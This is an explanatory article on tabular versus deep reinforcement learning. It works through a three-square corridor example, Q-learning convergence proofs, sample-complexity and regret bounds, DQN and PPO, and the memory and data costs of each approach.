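# Tabular and deep reinforcement learning: guarantees, interpretability, scale and sensitivity to hyperparameters

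## What separates tabular from deep reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from rewards, numbers that follow its actions and measure how well things are going. Nobody supplies the right answers. The program tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts. Most methods estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, and those estimates have to live somewhere. Tabular reinforcement learning stores a separate number for each situation, or for each pair of a situation and an action. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network, a large adjustable formula, to compute the numbers from a description of the situation. (The network may also choose the actions directly, or predict how the environment will respond.)

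Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning, the best-known tabular algorithm, in 1989. The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels in 2013, uses almost the same update but replaces the table with a neural network. Most differences between tabular and deep reinforcement learning follow from that change.

### A corridor with three squares

Murphy (2025) works through a small example in *Reinforcement Learning*. A corridor has three squares, s1, s2 and s3 from top to bottom, with an exit at each end. The agent, the program that makes the decisions, can move up or down. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1. Every other move, including leaving by the top exit, gives 0. Either exit ends the episode.

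This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and the rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the corridor every probability is 0 or 1, because a move down always goes down. If the floor were slippery, a move down might work only four times in five, but the corridor would still be an MDP.

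A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. "Always go down" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". To compare policies one needs a score, and the usual one is the return, the sum of all future rewards with each later reward shrunk by a further factor γ, the discount factor:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in s1 and walks straight down gets 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. An agent in s2 has no reason to prefer either direction if γ = 0, because only the next reward counts, or if γ = 1, because it can go up to s1, turn round and still collect the full 1 later.

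The Q-value of an action in a state is the return to expect from taking that action and then following a given policy. For the best policy, with γ = 0.9, the corridor's Q-values are:

| State | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| s2 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| s3 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Moving up from s2 is worth 0.73 because the detour adds two steps (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73). Moving up from s1 is worth nothing because it leads out of the wrong door. The table also gives the best policy, which is to take the action with the larger number in each row.

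### Planning with a known model, learning without one

Those six numbers can be found in two quite different ways, which people probably confuse because both fill in a table.

Value iteration is a planning method that uses a complete model of the MDP, with every probability and reward, and never moves an agent. It sets every entry in the table to zero, then repeatedly sweeps through the table, replacing each entry with the immediate reward plus the discounted best Q-value of the next state. This replacement is called a Bellman backup, and it averages over the possible next states when transitions are random. In the corridor, the first sweep puts a 1 at "s3, down" and leaves the rest at zero. The second puts 0.9 at "s2, down". The third reaches s1 and also puts 0.81 at "s3, up". The fourth completes the table.

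Q-learning gets no model. It has only experience, single steps of the form "in state s the agent took action a, received reward r and landed in s′". After each step it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the old value moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose we change the corridor's rewards so that the bottom exit gives 10 and the step from s2 to s3 gives 1. Partway through training, the table holds 2 for "s2, down", and the best entry for s3 is 4. The agent moves down from s2 and receives a reward of 1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, which exceeds the old value by 2.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the entry moves half of that distance, to 2 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 3.3.

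The 4 in that calculation is the table's current estimate, and a poor one, since an agent in s3 can collect 10 on its next move. The target of 4.6 is therefore also wrong (the true value is 10), though it is based on slightly more information than the estimate being updated. Updating one estimate towards another in this way is called bootstrapping. The alternative is to wait until the episode ends and use the actual return. This avoids the circularity, but Murphy notes that such estimates vary a great deal between runs because each adds up many random rewards.

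Murphy follows Q-learning through five episodes with the original rewards and a learning rate of 1. In the first, the agent wanders and receives a reward only on its last step, so only the value of "s3, down" changes. The second episode updates a value in s2 to 0.9, the third updates one in s1 to 0.81, and by the end of the fourth the table matches the one above. In the fifth, the agent tries the top exit and gets no reward, so that exit's value stays at zero. As in value iteration, the values spread backwards from the goal, but only through the squares the agent visited. Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every state-action pair forever and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

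Theorems about value iteration therefore concern computing time, while theorems about Q-learning concern experience. Experience is often much harder to obtain, for instance when each step wears out a robot. Some methods combine the two approaches by estimating a model from experience and then planning with it.

A Q-learning agent usually takes the action with the highest current value but sometimes explores by taking a random one. Suppose it moves from s1 to s2 and its next move will be a random step up. Q-learning ignores that step and computes the target for "s1, down" from the best entry in s2, giving 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. SARSA, a closely related algorithm, uses the action the agent will actually take, giving 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66. SARSA is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, including the random actions, whereas Q-learning is off-policy and learns about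 the best policy from data that another policy gathered. That data can come from an earlier version of the agent or from the log of a system that had nothing to do with reinforcement learning.

### What sharing parameters changes

Nothing so far needs a neural network. The corridor's table has six entries, each stored separately, so an update to "s3, down" leaves the other five unchanged.

The "down" column can also be computed instead of stored. If the squares are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the value of moving down from square n can be set to w × n, where w is a single adjustable weight. The "up" values stay at zero. This is about the simplest form of function approximation. The weight starts at 0, and the agent steps down from s3 and collects its reward of 1. Gradient descent, the standard way to train such formulas, changes w in proportion to the error (here 1) and to n (here 3). With a learning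 rate of 0.1, w becomes 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 0.3.

The three values are now 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. One step of experience at the bottom of the corridor has raised the value of moving down everywhere, including in squares where the agent has never received a reward. This is generalisation, and here it happens to change the values in the right direction.

The next step goes from s1 to s2. The prediction for s1 is 0.3 and the target is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, a gap of 0.24. The same rule raises w to 0.324, which raises the prediction for s1 to 0.324. But the value of s2 depends on the same weight, so it rises to 0.648 and the target rises to 0.583. The update has therefore widened the gap to 0.259.

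In ordinary use, steps from s3 would keep w bounded. If the updates came from s1 alone, w would grow without limit. Murphy describes this problem as the network "chasing its own tail". It cannot happen in a table, because correcting the entry for s1 does not change the target from s2. Generalisation and instability both come from sharing a weight across several states. The toy formula also cannot produce 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00 together, whatever the value of w. A network with many weights can fit far more patterns than w × n can, but it still shares its weights across states.

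### How DQN replaces the table

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) had good reason to accept that risk in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One screen does not show which way a ball is moving, so the state of an Atari game is strictly the whole sequence of screens and actions so far. This still gives a finite MDP, which a table could handle in theory. In practice, the same sequence hardly ever recurs, and a table would learn about each one separately, "without any generalisation".

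Their network takes in the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and puts out one Q-value for each possible action. Its layers, as they describe them, come to roughly 680,000 weights. Training replaces the table update with a squared error,

( r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )²

where θ stands for the network's weights and θ⁻ for an older copy of them. Gradient descent nudges θ to shrink the error and treats the target as if it were a constant. Apart from the squaring, the expression is the bracket from the Q-learning rule. In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, the labels stay put. Here, as Mnih and colleagues point out, the targets depend on the network's own weights.

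Two additions partly control this. The replay buffer stores past steps, a million frames' worth in the 2013 system, and each update uses 32 steps drawn from it at random. A single step can therefore serve many updates. Random draws also give the network more varied data than training on frames in order, since consecutive frames look nearly alike. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best current action is to move left. Its new data then come mostly from the left-hand side and influence the next update, which in turn influences what data it collects. This feedback loop can end in a bad policy or in divergence, and drawing at random from a long history dampens it. Replay requires an off-policy method such as Q-learning, because most of the buffer comes from earlier versions of the agent.

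The target network is the older copy θ⁻. The 2013 algorithm did not keep a separate copy, but the 2015 version, which played 49 Atari games, did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the algorithm refreshes the copy only periodically, so the target does not shift with every gradient step. In the one-weight corridor, the target for s1 would stay at 0.54 while w caught up with it, then jump to 0.97 at the next refresh. Because the target still moves, though less often, Murphy classes the target network as a heuristic.

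### PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the other deep method in this comparison. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) trains a network that outputs the probabilities of the actions, so the network is the policy. A second estimate, the value of each state, is used only to compute an action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that state. The algorithm runs the current policy for a while, computes the advantages, and makes several passes over that batch to raise the probability of the better actions. It then discards the batch and collects a new one, which makes PPO an on-policy method. The repeated passes can push the policy far beyond what the batch supports, so PPO limits them by clipping. It compares an action's new probability with its old one and gives no credit for further change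 once the ratio has moved too far in the direction that improves the objective, typically by 20 percent. If the policy used to go down from s2 half of the time and going down turned out well, the objective gives credit for raising that probability to 0.6 but no further. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping. Without it the average was −0.39, pulled down by one task on which training left the robot much worse than random. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) lists PPO among the most popular on-policy algorithms.

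### Four points of comparison

Separate entries and shared weights differ on four counts, and the corridor gives a first look at each.

One difference is in their guarantees. Each entry in a table has its own error, which later visits can correct without changing the other entries, and proofs can rely on this. In the w × n corridor, a correction could widen the gap it was meant to close. We therefore need to ask what can be proved about each approach, under which assumptions, and whether those assumptions hold in problems people care about.

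A tabular method must store a value for every state-action pair and gather some experience of each, so its memory and data needs both grow with the number of pairs. A deep network stores only its weights and can apply what it learns in one state to others, but DQN still trained on ten million frames for each game. Which approach needs less memory and data depends on the size of the problem and how much its states have in common.

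Tabular and deep methods also differ in their hyperparameters, the settings that someone has to choose before training starts. The tabular agent in the corridor needs a learning rate and an exploration rate. DQN adds the shape of the network, the size of the buffer, the number of steps in each update and the schedule for refreshing the target network, and PPO has its own list. Mnih and colleagues used one configuration for all seven of their games, but to make a single learning rate work they had to reduce every reward to +1, 0 or −1. Schulman and colleagues wanted a method that would succeed on many problems without tuning, and in their robot tests the average score varied from 0.70 to 0.82 across clipping ranges between 10 and 30 percent. How much such choices matter in general has to be measured, as does the effect of the seed, the number that starts the random generator.

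The last difference is interpretability, or how well a person can read and check what the program has learned. The corridor's table has only three rows, and a reader can find the entry behind any decision. In DQN, by contrast, none of the 680,000 weights belongs to a particular state. But a table for a realistic problem might have millions of rows, and it is less obvious how a reader could use one that large.

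## What is guaranteed when values are kept in a table?

Nearly all the guarantees for tabular methods rest on the fact that the Bellman backup brings any two tables of values closer together. Value iteration therefore converges to the correct table from any starting point, and a longer proof shows that Q-learning does too. How much experience an agent needs is a separate, harder question, and theorists closed the main gap in the answer only in 2023.

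### Why a backup brings tables closer

Write T for a backup of the whole table:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability p. Suppose two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, differ by at most 10 in every entry, and we back up both with γ = 0.9.

If the best entry in Q₁'s row for one next state is 7, then the same action is worth at least −3 in Q₂, so the best entry in Q₂'s row is at least −3. The argument also works with the tables swapped, so the two best entries differ by at most 10, even if they belong to different actions. The backup then averages the best entries over the possible next states, using the same probabilities for both tables, so the averages also differ by at most 10. Multiplying by 0.9 reduces this limit to 9. Adding the same reward to both tables doesn't change the difference, so after one backup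 they differ by at most 9.

Mathematicians call an operation like this a contraction. The next backup reduces the limit to 8.1, the one after that to 7.29, and after 44 backups it is 10 × 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.097. With a discount factor of 0.99, getting below 0.1 takes 459 backups.

It follows that at most one table can stay unchanged under the backup, because the backup shrinks the gap between any two different tables and can't do that while leaving both unchanged. Such a table does exist, because repeated backups change the table by less and less until it settles. Its entries are the Q-values of the best policy. Regehr and Ayoub (2021) also show, in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, that no entry is larger in absolute value than the largest absolute reward divided by 1 − γ. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 10. A table of zeros is then wrong by at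 most 10, so 44 sweeps of value iteration bring every entry within 0.1 of its true value, whatever the number of states, though each sweep takes longer when there are more of them. The corridor needed only four sweeps because nothing in it is random and every path to the exit is short.

A nearly correct table also gives a nearly optimal policy. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) states that an agent that always takes the action with the highest entry loses at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the table's largest error. That factor is 18 for γ = 0.9, which is a weak guarantee, but the loss is often zero because the table still ranks the best action first. In the corridor, the smallest gap between actions is in s2, where they are worth 0.90 and 0.73, so any table with all its errors below 0.08 ranks the actions correctly.

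### Learning the same table from samples

Q-learning updates from one observed next state at a time, without transition probabilities to average over. In the slippery corridor, one move down in five fails and leaves the agent in place. If the table still holds the values for the dry floor, the target for "s2, down" is 0.9 × 1.00 = 0.90 after a successful move and 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81 after a slip. A Bellman backup would use the weighted average, 0.882. Q-learning estimates that average by moving the stored value part of the way towards each target.

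Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that it succeeds under these conditions:

- The MDP has finitely many states and actions, and a table stores each Q-value separately.
- The rewards are bounded, and the discount factor is below 1.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state-action pair, the learning rates on its visits add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

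Every entry then converges to its optimal value with probability 1. Exceptions are possible in principle, such as a run in which the agent slips on every move forever, but their total probability is zero. The learning rates 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the last condition because their sum grows without limit while their squares add up to about 1.64.

The proof turns the agent's experience into a card game. Each card records one step's state, action, reward, next state and learning rate, and the cards form a deck with the newest on top. The bottom card holds the initial table. A player in state s who chooses action a searches down the deck for cards with that state and action. At each match, the player flips a coin that lands heads with a probability equal to the card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state, and plays on with only the cards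 below. On tails, the search continues. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial value, and the game ends.

The best achievable score in this game, from a given state and action, is exactly the Q-learning entry. When a new card with learning rate α is added on top, the player uses it and gets its target with probability α, and otherwise plays as before. The new value is therefore α times the target plus (1 − α) times the old value, which is the Q-learning update. The rest of the proof uses the conditions to show that the game comes to resemble the real MDP as the deck grows.

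The chance of getting past every matching card to the bottom is the product of all the factors (1 − α). It goes to zero only if the learning rates add up to infinity, which in turn requires infinitely many visits. Suppose the rates shrink too fast, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The product then approaches 1/2, and half of the initial guess stays in the table forever. If they do not shrink at all, the newest card keeps too much weight. At a constant rate of 0.5, half of the entry for "s2, down" always comes from the latest move, so the entry jumps each time the agent slips. The condition on the squares ensures that the influence of any single card fades and the game's transition frequencies approach the true probabilities. (The dry corridor could use a constant learning rate of 1 because it had no randomness to average out.)

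Rewards are bounded and discounted, so the distant future has a limited effect. The player moves down the deck with every turn and eventually reaches old cards, where the frequencies are unreliable, but by then discounting has made the remaining rewards negligible. Because there are finitely many state-action pairs, the estimates for all of them are eventually good at the same time.

Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, gave a different proof that uses the contraction directly. If γ = 0.9 and every entry stays within 10 of its optimal value from some time on, each target is a number within 9 of the optimal value plus noise that averages to zero. Old values fade and the noise averages out, so every entry eventually stays within, say, 9.1. Repeating the argument from 9.1 gives a smaller bound, and the bounds shrink towards zero. Tsitsiklis first had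 to show that the entries stay bounded, because the argument needs a bound to start from.

Tsitsiklis points out that the 1992 card-game argument implicitly assumes a schedule of updates fixed in advance, whereas a practical agent decides where to go next from what it has learned so far. His proof allows for such agents, and also for rewards with no fixed bound, provided that their variance is finite.

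Some published convergence proofs in reinforcement learning have had errors or gaps. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, mentions a peer-reviewed paper with a major result that was later acknowledged as false in an erratum, and a well-known textbook with a gap that was fixed in the second edition. Zhang therefore wrote the first computer-checked convergence proof for Q-learning, using the language Lean. One equation that most authors would write down without comment took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project. The theorem is narrower than Tsitsiklis's because it requires the agent to follow one fixed policy and the learning rate at step t to be 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1. Zhang attributes this range to the proof technique.

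### How long is "eventually"?

An agent could meet all of these conditions and still have a useless table after a billion steps. Nanda and Chen quantify how long learning takes for an agent that explores roughly as agents do in practice. It picks a random action with a small probability and otherwise favours actions with higher Q-values, so its policy changes with every update. Earlier analyses of such agents assumed that every policy the agent might adopt keeps visiting all states frequently. Nanda and Chen assume only that some policy exists under which the agent can get from any state to any other. They also show that this assumption is needed, because if the agent leaves a state and can never return, that state's entry gets only finitely many updates and may stay wrong forever.

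Nanda and Chen prove that, with a constant learning rate, the expected squared error shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor roughly proportional to that rate. If the learning rate is chosen to suit the desired accuracy, halving the error takes about four times as much experience. The other factors in the bound are much worse. The speed at which the error shrinks contains the term (exploration rate / number of actions)^r, where r is roughly the number of steps it takes to get from any state to any other. With an exploration rate of 0.1, two actions and r = 10, the term is about 10⁻¹³. It is this small because the bound allows for an agent that has to cross the whole MDP by lucky random moves. Real agents may do far better, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The analysis also does not extend to the simplest rule for choosing actions, which takes the highest-valued action except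 when exploring, and Nanda and Chen know of no finite-time analysis that does.

Theorists compare algorithms using two standard measures, usually for undiscounted episodes of exactly H steps. The MDP has S states and A actions, the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and H, and the agent plays K episodes.

An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the probability that it returns a policy more than 1 short of the best is at most 5%. The algorithm's sample complexity is the number of episodes it needs to meet this guarantee.

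Regret adds up the losses along the way:

Regret(K) = Σ [ V\*(s₁) − V^π(s₁) ], summed over the K episodes

Here s₁ is the episode's starting state, V\* is the highest expected reward achievable from s₁, and V^π is the expected reward from s₁ under π, the policy the agent used in that episode. An agent that explores recklessly for a thousand episodes and then returns an optimal policy does well on the PAC measure but badly on regret.

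Low regret implies a PAC-style guarantee. If the regret after K episodes is R, the K policies fell short of the optimal policy by R/K on average, so a policy picked at random from them has an expected loss of R/K. If R grows like √K, this loss falls like 1/√K.

### Optimism

Random exploration can be very slow. Suppose an agent must cross a corridor of 20 squares, where one of two actions leads forward and the other sends it back to the start. If it chooses between them with equal probability, it gets through in about one attempt in a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). The algorithms with the best guarantees explore deliberately, by giving a bonus to actions they have rarely tried.

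For example, an agent might choose between two actions by adding a bonus of 1/√n to each action's average reward, where n is the number of times it has tried that action, and taking the one with the higher score. It has tried the first action 100 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and the second only 4 times, with an average of 0.4. The scores are 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so it takes the second action. If that action's average stays at 0.4, its score falls below 0.7 after the twelfth try, and the agent goes back to the first. The agent loses about 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 in reward over the eight extra tries. If the second action had been better, the agent would probably have found out during those tries.

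*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to whole MDPs with a modified version of the Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP) algorithm.

1. For each state, action and step of the episode, count the visits, average the rewards and record how often each next state followed. This gives an estimated model.
2. Start from the last step and work backwards. Set each Q-value to the average reward, plus the estimated average value of the next state, plus a bonus, and cap the total at H, since no episode can bring more.
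3. Play the action with the highest Q-value in every state.
4. Whenever some count reaches a power of two, update the model and go back to the second step.

The bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√n and is larger where the value of the next state varies more. It is large enough that, with high probability, the computed Q-values are never below the true optimal ones. If the agent follows these Q-values and does as well as they predicted, it has lost nothing compared with the optimal policy. If it does worse, the overestimate came from bonuses along its path, which shrink with the new visits.

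Adding up the bonuses gives a rough estimate of the total loss, or regret. An entry with n visits contributes bonuses of 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, or about 2√n. The table has SAH entries, one for each state, action and step, and K episodes make KH visits. If these spread evenly, each entry gets K/(SA) visits, and the bonuses sum to about 2H√(SAK) over all entries. This sum must be multiplied by the typical spread of the next state's value. The variances of that value along an episode add up to no more than about H², the largest possible order for the variance of the total reward. This averages to a variance of H per step and therefore a spread of √H, which is smaller than the cautious estimate of H based only on the value's range of 0 to H. The regret is then about √(SAH³K).

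### Matching bounds and burn-in

No algorithm can beat this rate on every MDP. The hardest problems hide one slightly better choice among the SAH combinations of state, action and step. Suppose that choice raises the chance of a total reward near H by ε/H, so that missing it costs ε. Detecting a difference of ε/H in a probability takes about (H/ε)² trials, and each episode can test only one combination. Going through them all takes about SAH × H²/ε² episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper and lower bounds therefore agree:

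- Sample complexity: about SAH³/ε² episodes.
- Regret: about √(SAH³K), or HK if that is smaller, because no agent can lose more than H per episode.

Consider a small problem with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, where the total reward in an episode is at most 10. Learning a policy whose total reward is within 1 of the best takes about 80 × 1,000 = 80,000 episodes. The next section compares data needs, including those for large state spaces.

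The UCBVI algorithm had reached this regret rate in 2017, but only after a very long run. Its regret bound is √(SAH³K) + S²AH³, and the second term dominates until K reaches S³AH³. Theorists call this minimum K the burn-in cost. Zhang and colleagues compile it for several algorithms. The right-hand column gives the values for the small problem above, again without constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Episodes before the optimal rate holds | S = 20, A = 4, H = 10 |
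|---|---|---|
| UCBVI (2017) | S³AH³ | 32 million |
| UCBMQ (2021) | SAH⁵ | 8 million |
| MVP, original (2021) | S³AH | 320,000 |
| MVP, modified (2023) | 1 | 1 |

An estimated model contains a probability for every combination of state, action and next state, so its size grows with S². Earlier analyses of model-based algorithms held only when there were more data points than probabilities. The algorithm also computes its values from the same data it uses to estimate the model, so the errors in the two depend on each other. Updating only when a count doubles makes this dependence easier to handle, because the model for each entry then changes at most log₂ K times and the proof has far fewer cases to cover. Zhang and colleagues used this to prove the optimal rate for every K ≥ 1.

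That settles the question as theorists had posed it, but the logarithms are not small. The full bound has the fifth power of log(SAHK/δ) under the square root. For the small problem, with δ = 0.05 and the unstated constant taken to be 1, the bound drops below the trivial limit HK only after more than 30 billion episodes. The algorithm may learn much sooner than that, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

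Formulas from different papers are also hard to compare directly. Zhang and colleagues allow the transition probabilities to change from one step of the episode to the next, so their table needs SAH entries. If the probabilities stay the same, the agent can pool experience from all steps, and the leading terms usually lose one factor of H, giving SAH²/ε² and √(SAH²K). Some authors count single steps instead of episodes, which multiplies the sample complexity by H. Papers on discounted problems use 1/(1 − γ) in place of the horizon.

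### Policy gradient on a table

A table can also hold a policy. The softmax version stores a number θ(s, a) for each state-action pair and takes action a in state s with probability proportional to e^θ(s, a). Policy gradient methods adjust these numbers to raise the expected return. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, credit Agarwal and colleagues with proving that this converges to the highest possible expected return, even though the return may have flat regions as a function of θ, given exact gradients and a small enough step size. Mei and colleagues later showed that the number of updates needed to get within ε of that return grows only as 1/ε, multiplied by a factor whose dependence on the MDP they left open.

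Li and colleagues showed that this factor can be enormous. They built an MDP with at most three actions per state and started from a policy that chooses among them uniformly. The algorithm gets exact gradients, so it never has to explore or estimate anything. It still needs at least on the order of

(1/η) · S^(2^(c/(1 − γ)))

updates, where η is the step size and c a constant, before the average loss over states falls to 0.07, with rewards between −1 and 1. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) sits in an exponent of an exponent.

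The states that matter form a chain, and the right action in one state becomes the better choice only after the policy has improved in earlier ones. Until then a wrong action looks better, and the probability of the right one shrinks. The gradient for an action is proportional to its probability, so by the time the right action looks better, its updates are tiny. Li and colleagues prove that the number of updates a state needs is at least about the number needed by the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If one state needs 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later need at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

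A variant called natural policy gradient avoids the problem by rescaling the updates. Its known bound, of order 1/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, does not depend on the number of states. Li and colleagues regard natural policy gradient as the basis of PPO and think their result partly explains why PPO does better in practice. Their theorem, however, covers only tables and exact gradients.

### What the guarantees leave out

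The worst-case bounds depend only on S, A and H, so they are the same for an easy problem and a hard one of equal size. Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two policies that act identically except in a few states, which the agent reaches with a probability of at most 3ε. Estimating the value of each policy separately takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes, most of them spent on states where the choice between the two makes no difference. The lower bound they prove for this example is only of order 1/ε, which accounts for the episodes needed to learn how often the agent reaches the rare states. With ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, these figures are 10,000 and 100 episodes.

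Some algorithms adapt automatically to easy problems. Zhang and colleagues prove a second regret bound for their version of MVP that depends on how random the outcomes are. In a nearly deterministic MDP, the bound stays around SAH² however many episodes the agent plays, which is 8,000 for the small problem above, again ignoring logarithms. It is still unknown, even for tables, how far such problem-specific bounds can be improved.

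All of these theorems also assume that the state contains everything relevant to the next decision. Suppose two squares of a maze look the same to the agent, but the exit is to the left of one and to the right of the other. The table has a single row for both squares, and no entry in that row can be right for both. Rules that change over time cause a similar problem. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, tested ordinary Q-learning in a gridworld whose dynamics change during the episode. It failed to find the best path, while versions that keep separate values for each time step found it. Adding the time or the recent history to the state can restore the Markov property, but each addition enlarges the table.

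Q-learning takes the reward as given. If the corridor's designer had mistakenly attached the reward of 1 to the top exit as well, Q-learning would converge with probability 1 to a table that sends the agent out of the wrong exit from s1, and a better algorithm would only reach that result sooner.

These guarantees also don't prevent an agent from doing harm while it learns. The convergence theorem requires it to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the disastrous ones. A PAC guarantee covers only the final policy. Regret does count losses during learning, but it treats many small losses as equivalent to one large loss with the same total. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a clinical trial, which cannot assign patients to a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm converges. The mathematical setting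 also understates the harm of mistakes, because it assumes that each episode starts afresh or, in Nanda and Chen's analysis, that some policy can always lead back to any earlier state. That may not be true for a robot that has fallen down the stairs.

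## How much memory and data does each approach need?

The bounds for tabular methods grow with S, the number of states, which increases exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. If a company tracks the stock in ten warehouses and rounds each level to one of ten values, there are 10¹⁰ (ten billion) possible states. An eleventh warehouse would raise that to a hundred billion. Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality in the 1950s.

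### How a table grows

With 4 actions, the company's Q-learning table has 40 billion entries, which take up 160 gigabytes at four bytes each. An ordinary disk can hold that. If episodes last 20 steps and the best action depends on how many steps remain, the agent needs a separate table for each step, or 3.2 terabytes in all. A model of the environment can be far larger: Zhang and colleagues note that it may take S²AH probabilities, which is 8 × 10²¹ here. (In practice a program would store only the transitions it has seen.)

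A tabular method has to cut continuous variables into bins. Four continuous variables describe a pole balanced on a moving cart: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. Ten bins for each variable give 10,000 states, and halving the width of the bins gives 160,000. A robot arm with seven joints has an angle and a speed for each joint, so ten bins per variable give 10¹⁴ states. Wider bins keep the table small, but they lump together situations that call for different actions.

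DQN's input from an Atari game is four screens of 84 by 84 pixels. With 256 shades of grey, there are about 10^67,970 possible inputs, though nearly all of them are random noise that no game would show. The network's 680,000 weights fit into 2.7 megabytes. Most of DQN's memory goes to the replay buffer of stored experience, where a million frames at one byte per pixel take up 7 gigabytes. Neither the network's size nor the buffer's depends on the number of states.

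### What the tabular bound demands

Data is usually a bigger problem than memory. The best possible tabular algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and ε the allowed error. With 4 actions, 20 steps per episode, rewards between 0 and 1, and an allowed error of 2 (a tenth of the highest possible total reward), this comes to 8,000 episodes per state.

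| States | Episodes | Steps | Time at a million steps per second | Time at ten steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800,000 | 16 million | 16 seconds | 19 days |
| 10,000 | 80 million | 1.6 billion | 27 minutes | 5 years |
| 10 billion | 8 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 51 years | 5 million years |

A fast simulator might run a million steps per second and a robot ten. Halving the allowed error would quadruple every figure.

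The matching lower bound holds for every algorithm, including DQN, so for any learner, some problem of the given size requires about this much data. A learner could still need much less data on other problems if it makes correct assumptions about how the states are related.

Suppose a lock has ten dials of ten digits each. If it gives no sign until all ten digits are right, each wrong guess rules out only one of ten billion combinations, and nobody can shorten the search. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, a person needs at most 100 tries, because a click on the first dial means the same thing whatever the other dials show. A table with a separate entry for each combination cannot carry that information from one combination to another. When the first dial clicks at 7, only one entry changes, and the entries for the other 999,999,999 combinations that start with 7 stay the same.

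The lower bound applies to learners that must be able to handle the silent lock. Merging states that behave alike can also shrink the table, but someone has to know or find out which states those are. A neural network relies on a looser assumption, roughly that similar inputs have similar values, and whether this saves data depends on the problem.

### From 38 days of play to two hours

The 2015 version of DQN trained for 50 million steps on each Atari game. Atari agents usually repeat each chosen action for four frames, so this is 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play at normal speed. This became the standard amount of training. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) write that it is common to test agents on dozens of tasks, "each using the equivalent of 30 days of experience".

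The Atari 100K test, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2020, allows 100,000 steps per game, 500 times fewer than DQN had. This is a little under two hours of play. The test uses 26 games that do not need advanced exploration or a long memory. Researchers report human-normalised scores, where a random policy scores 0 and a human player scores 1.

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), from 2023, is one of the strongest descendants of DQN on this test. Its network has about 39 million weights and learns more from each step. BBF can update the network several times per step, while DQN updates its network once every four steps. BBF also partly resets the network from time to time so that it doesn't overfit to the small amount of data, and trains it to predict its own internal description of future screens, which gives it something to learn from even when there is no reward.

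In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five BBF networks together and used the average of their Q-values, which is less noisy than any single estimate. All their agents made two updates per step and played every game with five seeds. They reported the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all scores so that a few very easy games can't dominate. The five networks together reached 0.96, against 0.84 for a single BBF, but the improvement is modest because they scored higher on only 15 of the 26 games. A single network widened to about the same total size scored 0.72, so extra weights alone did not make the agent more data-efficient.

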